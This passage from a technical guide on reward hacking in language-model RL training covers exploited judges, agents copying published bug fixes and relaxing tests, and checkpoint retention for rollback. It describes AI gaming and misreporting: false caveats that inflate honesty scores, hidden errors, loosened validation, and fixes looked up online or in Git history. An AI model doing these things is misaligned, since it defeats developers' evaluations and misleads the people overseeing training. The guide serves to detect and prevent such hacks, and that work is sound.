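The second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that also fooled the supposedly more reliable judge used to evaluate them. The best way to check the honesty mark is to compare the report's claims with the code, and people should do this for at least part of the sample.

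Tests need an independent check too. Before training, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged each attempt, and compared its verdict with the test result. The tests might be incomplete if they passed a solution the second agent judged wrong, or too strict if they failed one it judged right.

### Reading the highest-scoring rollouts

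The scores identify a component, but someone still has to find out how the model exploits it. The highest-scoring rollouts are a good place to start, although many of them are good work. Pairs of attempts at the same problem are more informative, especially if both pass the tests but get very different honesty scores. OpenAI compared outputs in this way to trace its models' mentions of goblins. The first feature a team notices may be one of several related ones. When OpenAI later searched its training data, it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

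Graders that score answers against criteria tend to err in familiar ways. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three types. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer did not state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a loose match in topic.

Once the team has noticed the caveat, it can delete that sentence from reports from step 660 and have the same judge mark them again. It can also add the sentence to reports on code it knows to be thoroughly tested, where the caveat is false. If deleting the sentence lowers the mark by 0.40 and adding it raises the mark by about as much, the judge is rewarding the sentence whether or not it is true.

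### Confirming with a short run

The editing test shows that the judge rewards caveats, but not that this reward taught the model to write them. To test whether it did, the team can start two short runs from the same checkpoint and change only the suspect component in one of them.

The clean checkpoint at step 550 is a poor starting point for this test because, even with the faulty judge, the exploitation rate would reach only about 0.3% after 40 steps. From step 600, the rate should climb from 1% to about 50% over the same number of steps. If it does so with the old judge but stays near 1% with a replacement, the team has strong evidence that the old judge was being exploited. The team can then discard both test policies.

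Replacing every honesty mark with the same number also makes the updates from the tests larger, because the total reward's spread shrinks and normalizing divides by that spread. At step 640, those updates would more than double. The team can avoid this by dividing by the spread of the original total instead.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports two single-change comparisons from training an agent to gain administrator rights on Linux test machines. The four runs started from the same checkpoint but used different rewards. Adding a bonus based on the number of rounds lowered held-out success at step 1,000 by 8 percentage points in both comparisons, from 83% to 75% and from 87% to 79%. Held-out success had also fallen in the runs without the bonus, so the bonus wasn't the only problem. With 100 test attempts per checkpoint, either difference alone could be chance, but their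 agreement makes that less likely.

Xiaomi made a similar comparison by training its smaller model on coding tasks with and without a grader that ranked solutions by quality. Without the grader, the model increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed configuration files to suit the evaluation. This suggests that rewarding the model only for passing tests encouraged these workarounds, and that the grader helped restrain them.

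### Two exploits, or one that has spread

Finding one exploit doesn't rule out another. In the invented run, 91% of reports contain the caveat at step 660, and each caveat adds 0.40 to the honesty mark, so caveats account for about 0.36 of the mark's 0.40 rise. Since independently judged honesty didn't improve, the remaining 0.04 may come from another exploit. To check, the team can delete the caveats, rescore the reports and read the ones that now score highest.

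Deleting one feature at a time can miss exploits that substitute for each other. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to any report with either a caveat or an apology. A report with both keeps its 0.9 after the team deletes either one, so neither seems to affect the score. The team has to delete them together as well as separately.

An exploit can also appear where nothing rewards it. Mythos Preview, for example, wrote notes to a reviewer in tasks that had no reviewer. Repairing the environment where developers first notice such a habit may therefore not stop it. To find the source, the team can compare the reward of attempts with and without the habit in each environment, and check where it became common first. The source is likely to be an environment where the habit appeared early and earned extra reward. In the others, the habit may spread without earning extra reward.

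### When the environment is at fault

Sometimes the scoring is sound but the task lets the agent find the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* and He et al. both report this in coding tasks where agents had to fix a bug and were rewarded for passing tests. Some agents found the published fix instead of working out their own.

Xiaomi's agents installed newer releases of the package they were supposed to repair, downloaded or cloned its updated source code, and read online discussions of the bug. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed pytest 5.4.3 and inspected its source. He et al. found their agents searching the project's Git history for the correct version and fetching source code with download tools, Python's package installer and Python's networking libraries.

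These cases would be hard to catch with most of the earlier steps. The component split would identify the tests, but the copied repair works, so it would pass better tests too. An independent judge who saw only the finished code would also approve it. The evidence is in the record of what the agent did, so He and colleagues had AI agents read the logged rollouts.

They disabled Git and hid its history from the agent, and they blocked network connections except to approved services. Xiaomi kept the Git history up to the version with the bug and removed everything later. It also cut off network access, told agents not to look up existing solutions, and deleted build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal the answer. A separate agent then searched the environments for further leaks. It kept finding ways to reach the answer that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training, so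 the company repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent found no more.

Xiaomi continued to check rollouts during training, and for most of its coding tasks the grader set the reward of any confirmed hack to zero before comparing the attempts in a group. For example, if a group of 16 attempts had four honest passes, four copied repairs and eight failures, honest and copied repairs would both have an advantage of +0.50 without this change. Setting the reward for copied repairs to zero gives honest repairs +0.75 and copied ones −0.25, so the update discourages copying.

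Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of logged rollouts throughout Xiaomi's final runs. At about 25,000 rollouts a step, that could still mean up to 500 in a single step, not counting any the grader failed to detect.

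## How often should checkpoints be saved, and how many kept?

Developers have to choose how often to save checkpoints, and how many to keep, before they know whether the model will exploit its reward. The number kept matters more than the save interval, which only modestly affects how much training a rollback loses. A run that saves after every step but keeps only the latest two checkpoints will have deleted the last one that predates the reward hacking long before anyone stops the run.

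### How much training a rollback loses

Going back to the latest clean checkpoint discards the detection delay, L, plus the gap between that checkpoint and the onset. The gap can be anything up to the save interval, τ. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere between two saves, the gap averages half the interval:

average steps lost = L + τ/2

The invented run began to exploit at step 580 and stopped at step 660, so L is 80. Different save intervals would have had these results:

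| Save interval | Latest clean checkpoint | Steps lost in the invented run | Average steps lost when L is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | step 400 | 80 + 180 = 260 | 180 |
| 50 | step 550 | 80 + 30 = 110 | 105 |
| 20 | step 560 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 90 |
| 10 | step 570 | 80 + 10 = 90 | 85 |
| 1 | step 579 | 80 + 1 = 81 | 80.5 |

Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps instead of every 200 reduces the training lost in a rollback by about 75 steps on average. Saving at every step would recover only about 25 more and require fifty times as many checkpoints. Detecting the exploit 40 steps after it begins, instead of 80, would recover 40 steps at any interval.

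### The best interval

Saving takes time too. Let C be the time one save adds to the run, measured in training steps, and let λ be the number of exploits per step that lead to a rollback. The average overhead for each step of training is then

overhead = C/τ + λ(L + τ/2)

A longer interval lowers the cost of saving but increases the training lost to each exploit. The overhead is smallest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero:

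−C/τ² + λ/2 = 0, so τ = √(2C/λ)

If a save takes as long as half a step and an exploit forces a rollback once every 500 steps, the best interval is √500, or about 22 steps. At that interval, saving adds 2.2% to the training time, and repeating the steps between the last clean save and the start of the exploit adds another 2.2%. The detection delay adds 16% whatever the interval. A team with a limited budget would therefore gain more from better monitoring than from faster checkpoints.

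The interval doesn't need to be exact. At either 10 or 50 steps, saving and gaps together take up 6% of training time instead of 4.5%. This helps because λ is mostly a guess, and one confirmed rollback at Anthropic is far too little data to estimate it. If the true rate were one exploit every 2,000 steps, the best interval would be 45 steps, and a team that saved every 22 would lose only about an extra 0.6% of its training time.

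Young derived the formula in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) for jobs interrupted by random failures. In his example, jobs on an IBM mainframe failed about once every 15 hours and a save took 15 seconds, which gave an interval of 21 minutes. He assumed that operators notice a failure essentially immediately, so his calculation doesn't include a detection delay.

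He also treated failures as random, but admitted that they cluster in practice because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". Reward hacking probably clusters for the same reason. A run that has just resumed with a repaired reward is more likely than usual to need another rollback, so that is a bad time to save or keep fewer checkpoints.

Hardware failures may already require more frequent saving than reward hacking does. Chen and colleagues cite a pretraining cluster of 100,000 GPUs that had over 3,000 interruptions a week. At the same rate, 1,000 GPUs would have an interruption about every 5.6 hours, or every 34 steps if a step takes ten minutes. With C still at 0.5, the formula gives an interval of about six steps between checkpoints. But recovering from a crash usually requires only the latest checkpoint, so someone designing a system for crashes has little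 reason to keep the older ones that a rollback after reward hacking needs.

### What silent errors have in common with reward hacking

A closer parallel from high-performance computing is the silent error, such as a flipped bit in memory, which corrupts a calculation without stopping it. The program may save the corrupted state several times before anyone notices. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) worked out how to save checkpoints when errors are detected late.

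They corrected an earlier paper by Lu, Zheng and Chien, which had concluded that a longer detection delay calls for a longer save interval. The delay adds the same amount of lost time to every error, however often the program saves, so, like extra downtime, it doesn't affect the best interval. With the figures above, the mistaken formula would give 24 steps instead of 22, which would do little harm. The mistake would matter more if the delay were as long as the time between exploits.

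Aupy and colleagues proved that the best interval doesn't depend on the delay when errors and delays are exponentially distributed. For other distributions, their result is an approximation that requires the delay to be much shorter than the time between errors. A delay of 80 steps, with 500 steps between errors, only roughly meets that condition. A version of their calculation that subtracts the delay from the time between errors gives an interval of 20 steps, which is close enough in practice.

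Unlike a bit flip, which seldom happens again when the program repeats the calculation, an exploit will return unless someone repairs the reward. Exploitation also grows gradually, so no single step separates good checkpoints from bad ones. Even with ordinary silent errors, according to *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), it is often impossible to know when the error occurred, and therefore which checkpoint is valid.

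Aupy and colleagues propose checking the program's state periodically, just before a save. A checkpoint that passes is known to be good, and the program never has to go back further than the last one that passed. How often to check depends on how long a check takes relative to a save. In one of their examples, a save takes 6 seconds and a check takes 100, and the best pattern is one check for every three checkpoints. When a save takes 60 seconds and a check takes 300, the best pattern is one check for every two checkpoints.

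An RL team could do something similar by generating 300 rollouts on a fixed set of problems every 100 steps and reading them for exploits. That is slightly more than one batch of 256, so it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to generate rollouts. The team would then keep the latest checkpoint that passed. But the guarantee holds only if the check catches every error, and 300 rollouts will usually miss an exploit that appears in 0.1% of them. Keeping the last two or three checkpoints that passed would be safer.

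### How many checkpoints to keep

The detection delay doesn't affect the best interval, but it determines how many checkpoints the team must keep. During a delay of L steps, the run saves up to L/τ checkpoints, rounded up, that already contain the exploit. The team needs all of those places plus one for the clean checkpoint:

number to keep = ⌈L/τ⌉ + 1

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With L at 80 and saves every 50 steps, the number is three, which matches the checkpoints the invented run needs, at steps 550, 600 and 650. With saves every 20 steps the number is five, which leaves no margin. The run saves at steps 580, 600, 620 and 640 after the clean checkpoint at 560, and if it also saves at 660 before the developers stop it, a cap of five deletes the checkpoint at 560. Raising the cap by one avoids this.

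*Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) describes the simplest case, in which the detection delay is no longer than the save interval. The latest checkpoint may then be corrupt, but the one before it is good, so two are enough. *What Broke & Why* also recommends keeping two, to save disk space in an RL run. If the invented run kept only two checkpoints, it would have to save them at least 80 steps apart, and a rollback would lose 120 steps on average at that interval. Saving every 20 steps would leave it with no clean checkpoint.

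Faster saves can make a rollback less likely to succeed. When each save takes less time, the best interval between saves is shorter, so a fixed number of checkpoints covers a shorter period, while errors take just as long to detect. Aupy and colleagues simulate a machine that keeps three checkpoints during ten days of work, with an error about every nine hours and an average detection delay of about 18 minutes. When a save takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every valid checkpoint at some point is about 1 in 2,600. When a save takes one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2.

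To bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000 without keeping more checkpoints, the faster machine has to lengthen its save interval to 111 minutes. That raises its wasted time from under 10% to 15%. For an RL run, it usually makes more sense to keep more checkpoints and express the retention rule as a number of training steps to cover instead of a number of files, so that coverage stays the same if someone later shortens the save interval.

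The formula also needs a pessimistic value of L. Developers can estimate the usual delay from exploits they have already dated, but some exploits will take much longer to notice. Suppose delays average 80 steps and follow an exponential distribution, which has many short delays and a few long ones. Keeping five checkpoints 20 steps apart would then leave no clean checkpoint about a third of the time. Keeping 13 would reduce that chance to below 5%.

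### How much storage this takes

Roitman puts a full checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model at about 840 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. The 32-bit weights and Adam's two running averages take four bytes each. Adding a 16-bit copy of the weights for generating rollouts brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a full checkpoint for a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 TB, of which only 0.2 TB is the 16-bit copy. A run that also trains a critic of the same size needs about twice as much.

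Saving every 20 steps over 1,000 steps produces 50 checkpoints, which take up 70 TB. Keeping only the five that cover a delay of 80 steps takes 7 TB, and keeping 13 takes about 18 TB.

Storing this much data costs little compared with training. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, keeping all 50 checkpoints would cost $1,750 a month. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on its larger RL run, which would be $2,600 per step if the run had lasted 1,000 steps. On those figures, a team should keep every checkpoint until the run is over and its evaluations are finished.

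The choice is harder for the largest runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run for agentic tasks with full checkpoints of 14.5 TB, saved every two steps. Covering a delay of 80 steps at that rate would take 41 checkpoints and about 595 TB. Keeping every checkpoint from 1,000 steps would take 7,250 TB and cost about $181,000 a month at the same price. A team in that position needs a rule for which old checkpoints to delete.

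### Thinning out old checkpoints

Developers can keep recent checkpoints close together and older ones further apart. They usually notice an exploit fairly soon, so they are most likely to need a recent checkpoint. Wide gaps also matter less when the rollback is already long. If the exploitation began 500 steps ago, going back another 100 discards only a fifth more training.

Suppose a run saves every 20 steps and keeps only the checkpoints listed below. At step 1,000 it would have 13 checkpoints, plus the model it started from.

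| Age of checkpoint | Spacing | Checkpoints kept at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 100 steps | 20 | 900, 920, 940, 960, 980, 1,000 |
| 101 to 200 | 40 | 800, 840, 880 |
| 201 to 400 | 80 | 640, 720 |
| 401 to 800 | 160 | 320, 480 |
| over 800 | 320 | none yet |

Under this rule, the gap between the onset and the latest clean checkpoint is at most 20 steps or half the detection delay, whichever is larger. At step 2,000 the rule would keep 17 checkpoints, only four more than at step 1,000. Aupy and colleagues suggested keeping some older checkpoints in place of the latest few to lower the risk of having no valid one, but they left this for later research.

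Another approach spreads the checkpoints over the whole run. *Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees* (Bringmann, Doerr and colleagues, 2013) studies how to do this when there is room for only *k* checkpoints and nobody knows in advance how long the computation will last or which point it will have to return to. The program can save only its current state, so it can't fill a gap later and can only choose which old checkpoint to replace.

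In a simple doubling scheme from earlier work, a run with room for 13 checkpoints saves one every 20 steps until the room is full, at step 260. It then saves every 40 steps, and each new checkpoint replaces one that doesn't fit the wider spacing. By step 520 all 13 are 40 steps apart, and the spacing starts to double again, to 80. The longest gap is never more than about twice what perfectly even spacing would give.

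Bringmann and colleagues measure a scheme by this ratio. If T is the length of the run so far, perfectly even spacing would make every gap T/(*k* + 1). A scheme with ratio *q* guarantees that

longest gap ≤ *q* × T/(*k* + 1)

"Online Checkpointing with Improved Worst-Case Guarantees" measures a scheme by the ratio of its longest gap between checkpoints to the gap under even spacing. It gives a scheme with a ratio of about 1.59 for large numbers of checkpoints, and one with a ratio of about 1.39 when the number is a large power of two. For any number below 60, it gives schemes with a ratio under 1.55. It also proves that no scheme can do much better than 1.30 for large numbers. With 13 checkpoints at step 1,000, even spacing would give gaps of 71 steps, so a ratio of 1.55 limits the longest gap to about 111 steps, compared with 143 for doubling.

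The improved schemes set both when to save and which checkpoint to replace. In the version for three checkpoints, the run saves each time it reaches 1.618 times its length at the previous save, and the new checkpoint replaces the oldest. If the run saves at step 660, it has checkpoints at about steps 252, 408 and 660. The longest gap is 252 steps, or 1.53 times the even spacing of 165. This would work poorly in the invented run, because going back from step 660 to step 408 loses 252 steps instead of 110. But if an exploit began at step 300, the run would still have a clean checkpoint at step 252, while keeping only the three latest checkpoints, at steps 550, 600 and 650, would leave none without the exploit.

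The table below compares the options for a run that stops at step 1,000, assuming full checkpoints of 1.4 TB each. The last three columns give the steps lost for three possible onsets of reward hacking. The doubling scheme replaces the oldest unwanted checkpoint first.

| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Onset at step 930 | Onset at step 580 | Onset at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 50 | 70 TB | 80 | 440 | 720 |
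| latest 5 | 7 TB | 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| latest 13 | 18 TB | 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 13, gaps widening with age | 18 TB | 80 | 520 | 1,000 |
| 13, spread by doubling | 18 TB | 120 | 440 | 760 |

Widening gaps between checkpoints work well when developers notice the exploit quickly, but can be expensive when they notice it very late. If the exploit begins at step 300 and the oldest surviving checkpoint is from step 320, that checkpoint already contains the exploit, so the team has to repeat the whole run. With every checkpoint kept, the team would have avoided repeating 280 of those steps, which cost $728,000 at $2,600 a step. The extra storage costs about $1,300 a month, so even a small chance of such a late discovery is a reason not to thin the checkpoints in a run of this size.

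The doubling scheme happens to look good at step 1,000 because its checkpoints are almost evenly spaced at that point. It still loses 40 more steps than the others when the hacking is discovered quickly, which is the most likely case. Teams that can't keep every checkpoint could combine the two approaches by keeping some of the latest checkpoints and spreading the rest over the run.

Under any retention rule, the training software should stop deleting checkpoints as soon as a monitor raises an alarm. Teams can also move old checkpoints to cheaper, more distant storage, although fetching them takes time. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that copying a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model between two Amazon cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes.

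### What a save costs in practice

How much a save slows training depends mainly on whether training has to wait for it. In a system where it does, *What Broke & Why* reports that a step normally took about 735 seconds, but one that coincided with a save took 965. The save took about 770 seconds but lengthened the step by only 230. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that only this added time counts as overhead, since the rest of the save runs in the background. C is therefore 230/735, or 0.31 steps, and with one exploit every 500 steps the best interval is about 18 steps.

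Asynchronous saving makes the pause in training much shorter. Training stops while the software copies the checkpoint from the GPUs to ordinary memory, then continues while the copy is written to disk. In Chen and colleagues' tests, with models of up to 235 billion parameters, the pause lasted about three seconds, or 1% of a step, and the write to disk took about ten seconds. They therefore save after every step. In pretraining, where steps are much shorter, developers typically save every ten or hundred steps.

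With C at 0.01, the best interval for reward hacking falls to about three steps. Shortening the interval from 50 steps to three would cut the training time lost to saving and gaps from 5% to 0.6%. But covering a delay of 80 steps would then take 28 checkpoints instead of three, or about 39 TB instead of 4 TB. When saving takes this little time, storage becomes the main limit on how short the interval can be.

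Storage also has to be fast enough to write each checkpoint before the next one is due. If each step of the Beam run took ten minutes, writing 14.5 TB every two steps would require a sustained speed of about 12 GB a second. The Beam developers report that checkpointing adds negligible overhead to training. They run the checkpointing service separately, so a copy already in memory still reaches the disk if the training job crashes or developers stop it in a hurry.

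*GoCkpt* (2025) shortens the pause further by spreading the copy over several training steps and then bringing all the parts to the same version. It reduced interruptions by 86.7% compared with the best earlier methods, but increased overall training speed by only 4.8%. An RL run whose steps last minutes would probably gain even less.

A fast save doesn't help if the file ends up in the wrong place. *What Broke & Why* describes how this can happen in containers, the isolated environments in which training software often runs. A path that looks like shared network storage can lead to the container's own temporary disk. The save appears to succeed, but the next container can't access the file, and a restart may load an old copy instead. Developers can catch this problem in advance by loading a checkpoint on a different machine.

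### Storing only what changed

Most of a model's 16-bit weights don't change from one RL step to the next. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights were identical after one step and over 98% after eight. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6% to 1.2% of weights changed per step in six open models learning software engineering, although they measured only the first five steps. They cite other reports of up to 2%.

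The cause is rounding in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, which stores only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.1 can change only in jumps of about 0.0005. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, one update moves it by roughly 0.000003, so it may take about 80 updates in the same direction before the weight rounds to the next value. The optimizer's 32-bit copy of the weights records these small changes.

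A team can therefore store one complete 16-bit copy and, for each later step, a patch containing only the values that changed. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky's patches averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the whole model. They used the patches to send new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, but a team could also keep the patches on disk. The 110 patches from steps 550 to 660 would take about 12 GB, less than a second complete copy.

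If patch size grows in proportion to model size, saving a patch at each of 1,000 steps would take about 1.5 TB for a 100-billion-parameter model. Adding a complete copy of the 16-bit weights every 100 steps would raise the total to 3.5 TB, which is less than the size of three full training checkpoints. The team could then recover the 16-bit weights from any step of the run.

The complete copies are necessary because a patch works only on the version it was computed from, as Jiang and colleagues point out. If one patch is missing, the later ones can't be used until the next complete copy. Patches should also store the new values, or the exact bits that changed, because storing arithmetic differences can introduce rounding errors.

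A patch can also cover many training steps. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 68.5% to 96.0% of parameters were unchanged after entire RL runs, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. A patch directly from the starting model to step 550 would be larger than a one-step patch, but it wouldn't depend on other patches.

This method does little to shrink full checkpoints. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of parameters receive a nonzero gradient at every step, so the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages change almost everywhere. *DataStates-LLM* notes that the optimizer's state makes up most of a checkpoint. *BitSnap* (2025) shrinks both the weights and the optimizer's state. It stores changes in the weights at a sixteenth of their original size, and halves the optimizer's state by rounding it to 8-bit values. If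 all 12 bytes of 32-bit data per parameter count as optimizer state, a checkpoint shrinks from 14 bytes per parameter to about 6. Because of the rounding, a resumed run won't repeat the original exactly, but this matters less after reward hacking than after a crash.

Other systems save only some layers each time. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves a layer when it has changed enough to matter, and used about 17 times less storage on average than LowDiff, an earlier system. *LLMTailor* combines partial checkpoints, including their optimizer states, into one that training can resume from. After reward hacking, the team must ensure that every piece was saved before the hacking began. If the software keeps only the newest copy of each layer, the combined checkpoint may mix layers saved before the model learned the exploit with layers saved afterward.

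### Weights-only copies for diagnosis

A 16-bit copy of the weights is enough to generate rollouts, so it can help a team work out when the exploitation began, even if it isn't the best place to resume from. For a 100-billion-parameter model, it takes a seventh of the space of a full checkpoint. Fifty such copies take 10 TB, and patches would take far less.

A team could therefore keep full checkpoints at widening gaps and weights-only copies every 20 steps for the whole run. With the 13 full checkpoints from the thinning example, this would take about 28 TB. If hacking began at step 580 and was discovered at step 1,000, the nearest clean full checkpoint would be at step 480, but the team would also have weights from step 560. Resuming from those weights would preserve 80 more steps of training but require a fresh optimizer. The restored model would behave as it did at step 560, because it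 generated its rollouts from the same 16-bit weights. The only weight updates lost would be those too small to have changed a 16-bit value.

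## Which checkpoint should the run go back to?

The best rollback point is usually the latest checkpoint that shows no sign of the exploit and still does honest work well. A team should go further back when a mistake would have serious consequences, because a checkpoint that looks clean can still have a weak tendency to exploit. If the model has drifted gradually towards whatever the reward measures, rather than learning one distinct trick, the best checkpoint often comes from after the reward became misleading.

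### Too late or too early

In the invented run, the candidates are the checkpoints at steps 600, 550 and 500. Going back to step 600 keeps the most training, but that checkpoint's policy already adds false caveats to 1% of its reports. If training resumed with the old judge, the rate would climb back to 50% in about 40 steps from step 600, or about 90 from step 550.

If the flaw is still there, resuming from step 550 instead of step 600 gives developers more time to notice the relapse but doesn't prevent it, because both runs would have false caveats in 50% of their reports by step 640. The choice matters most when the repair is incomplete. If the repaired judge still slightly favours caveats, so that their odds grow tenfold every 200 steps instead of every 20, then by step 1,000 a run resumed from step 600 would put them in half of its reports, and a run resumed from step 550 in about 0.6%.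 If the repaired judge neither rewards nor penalizes caveats, the rate stays near 1% for the run from step 600 and 0.003% for the run from step 550, or about 10,000 and 30 false caveats per million reports.

Real relapses are less regular. *SimHack*, which draws on 325 RL runs on coding problems, reports that the onset of hacking depends on the training settings and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. Two runs from the same checkpoint can therefore relapse at different times.

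No published experiment appears to have resumed one hacked run from several checkpoints with the same repaired reward and compared the results. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) came closest by varying how much cheating a model had seen before RL. Its models could earn reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the puzzle or its test. Six of the eight models didn't learn to cheat from RL alone. The researchers then tried fine-tuning those models before RL on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated.

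The fine-tuned models began RL with a cheating rate near zero, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, later peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't learn to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. A low measured rate at the start therefore didn't reliably predict how much a model would cheat after further training.

In another test, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them examples of cheating. All three models took longest to start cheating with the 5% mixture. One eventually cheated about 80% of the time with every mixture, while the other two cheated less with 5% than with 10% or 20%. By analogy, a run restarted from an earlier checkpoint should take longer to start cheating again, but it may end up cheating just as much. The analogy is loose because these models picked up the tendency by imitating examples,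 not from earlier steps of RL.

### A rule for choosing

A team can weigh the two mistakes by estimating a cost for each candidate:

expected cost = steps discarded + chance of contamination × K

A checkpoint is contaminated if it still has enough of the exploit to cause trouble after training resumes. K is the number of training steps lost by choosing such a checkpoint.

Developers don't know the true exploitation rates, so they have to estimate the chances. Suppose they put the chance of being clean at 0.4 for step 600, 0.9 for step 550 and 0.98 for step 500. The run stopped at step 660, which gives these costs:

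| Rollback point | Steps discarded | Chance of contamination | Cost if K = 50 | Cost if K = 200 | Cost if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 600 | 60 | 0.60 | 90 | 180 | 660 |
| step 550 | 110 | 0.10 | 115 | 130 | 210 |
| step 500 | 160 | 0.02 | 161 | 164 | 180 |

Step 600 is the best choice when K is 50, step 550 when K is 200, and step 500 when K is 1,000. The choice changes at K = 100 (50/0.5) and K = 625 (50/0.08). Each boundary is the number of extra steps discarded by going back to the earlier checkpoint, divided by the reduction in the chance of contamination. Because the boundaries are far apart, a rough estimate of K is often enough.

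Restarting RL from the beginning would discard 660 steps. Even if the original model had no tendency to exploit, restarting would be better than going back to step 500 only if K were above 25,000.

Developers should estimate the chance that a checkpoint is clean from the estimated onset of reward hacking and from tests of the checkpoint itself. Suppose they initially gave step 600 a 20% chance of being clean, then sampled 100 rollouts from it and found no exploit. If a contaminated checkpoint exploits in 1% of rollouts and a clean one almost never does, a contaminated checkpoint has a 37% chance of passing this test. The chance that step 600 is clean therefore rises to about 40%, the figure in the table.

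More testing is worthwhile here. With K at 200, sampling another 200 rollouts from step 600 would save about 11 training steps on average, and the test takes fewer rollouts than one training step. Nearly half the time, the sample would contain no exploit, and the team could go back only to step 600. Otherwise, it would reject that checkpoint.

### What belongs in the cost of a mistake

K should include only costs that an earlier checkpoint would have avoided. If the flaw remains at full strength, the exploit will come back whichever of the three checkpoints the run restarts from, so the full cost of that relapse isn't a reason to go further back.

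Suppose instead that a partial repair lets caveats spread from step 600 but not from step 550. The developers resume from step 600, notice the problem after 40 steps and go back to step 550. They lose those 40 steps and the 50 between the two checkpoints. If the hardware also sits idle for two days while they investigate, they lose another 288 steps at ten minutes a step. A one-in-ten chance that nobody notices the problem and they later have to repeat 1,000 steps adds an expected loss of 100. K is then 478, which favours step 550.

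K can be much smaller for a harmless habit that the repaired reward reliably penalizes. In the *MiMo-V2.6* runs, for example, confirmed hacks earned no reward and stayed below 2% of logged rollouts. A policy that exploits 1% of the time can be an acceptable starting point if the grader catches nearly every case. If a model has learned to deceive graders or tamper with tests, K also has to account for the wider behaviour changes that such hacking can cause. A team that couldn't confidently detect those changes might reasonably set K in the thousands.

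Using a single value of K is a simplification, since a 0.003% tendency usually does less damage than a 1% tendency. Accounting for this difference would make step 550 look better than it does in the table.

### What the discarded steps were worth

Repeating 50 steps takes about the same compute anywhere in a run, but the effect on the final model depends on how quickly the model is still learning. If a team has a fixed compute budget, rolling back means giving up the last part of the training it had planned.

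Suppose skill, as a share of its eventual maximum, follows this curve:

skill at step *t* = 1 − exp(−*t*/300)

With a budget of 1,000 steps, losing 110 means the run finishes at step 890, with a skill of 94.9% instead of 96.4%. With a budget of only 300 steps, the same loss means it finishes at step 190, with 46.9% instead of 63.2%. The shorter run loses about ten times as much skill because it ends while the model is still improving quickly. A team with a short budget could extend it, or count each discarded step as more than one when applying the rule.

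Training steps in which the model exploits the reward may be worth less than other steps. In the invented run, the share of tests passed rose by only 0.02 between steps 550 and 660, and independently judged honesty fell. Khalifa and colleagues found that some of their models abandoned correct solutions as they learned to cheat. But going back to any of the three candidates discards steps 601 to 660, when most of the exploitation happened, so the value of those steps doesn't affect the choice. The choice depends on how much the model learned between steps 500 and 600, when at least 99% of its reports were still free of the exploit.

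### When quality declines gradually

In the standard case of reward hacking, an exploit appears abruptly. The model is mostly learning to do the task honestly until the exploit spreads, and then that single habit accounts for most of the false reward. An imperfect reward can also lead a model astray through many small errors, none of them important alone. In this second case, called over-optimization, true quality typically improves at first, then peaks and declines while the reward keeps rising.

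Rolling back to before the training judge and a stronger judge disagreed can discard the best checkpoint. *Rubric Dropout* reports an example from a model trained to answer medical questions. On separate test questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, when the training judge's score was already about 29 percentage points higher. By step 600, the training judge's score had climbed to 72%, the gap had widened to 44 points, and the stronger judge's score had fallen below its peak.

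The peak can come much earlier. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model that learned to avoid committing to an answer. Its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while its reward rose. Accuracy may have peaked before step 15, so the team would have to test the original model too.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proposed a formula for this pattern. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score as a measure of true quality. For RL, the results fitted

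R = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

R is the gain in true quality since the start of RL, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the original one, and α and β are constants fitted to the experiment. The slope of the curve is α − β ln *d* − β, which is zero at

*d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Beyond that distance, further training lowers true quality. The gain at the peak is β*d*, and the formula gives the share of it that remains at other distances:

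| Distance from the original policy, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.25 | 97% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 0% |

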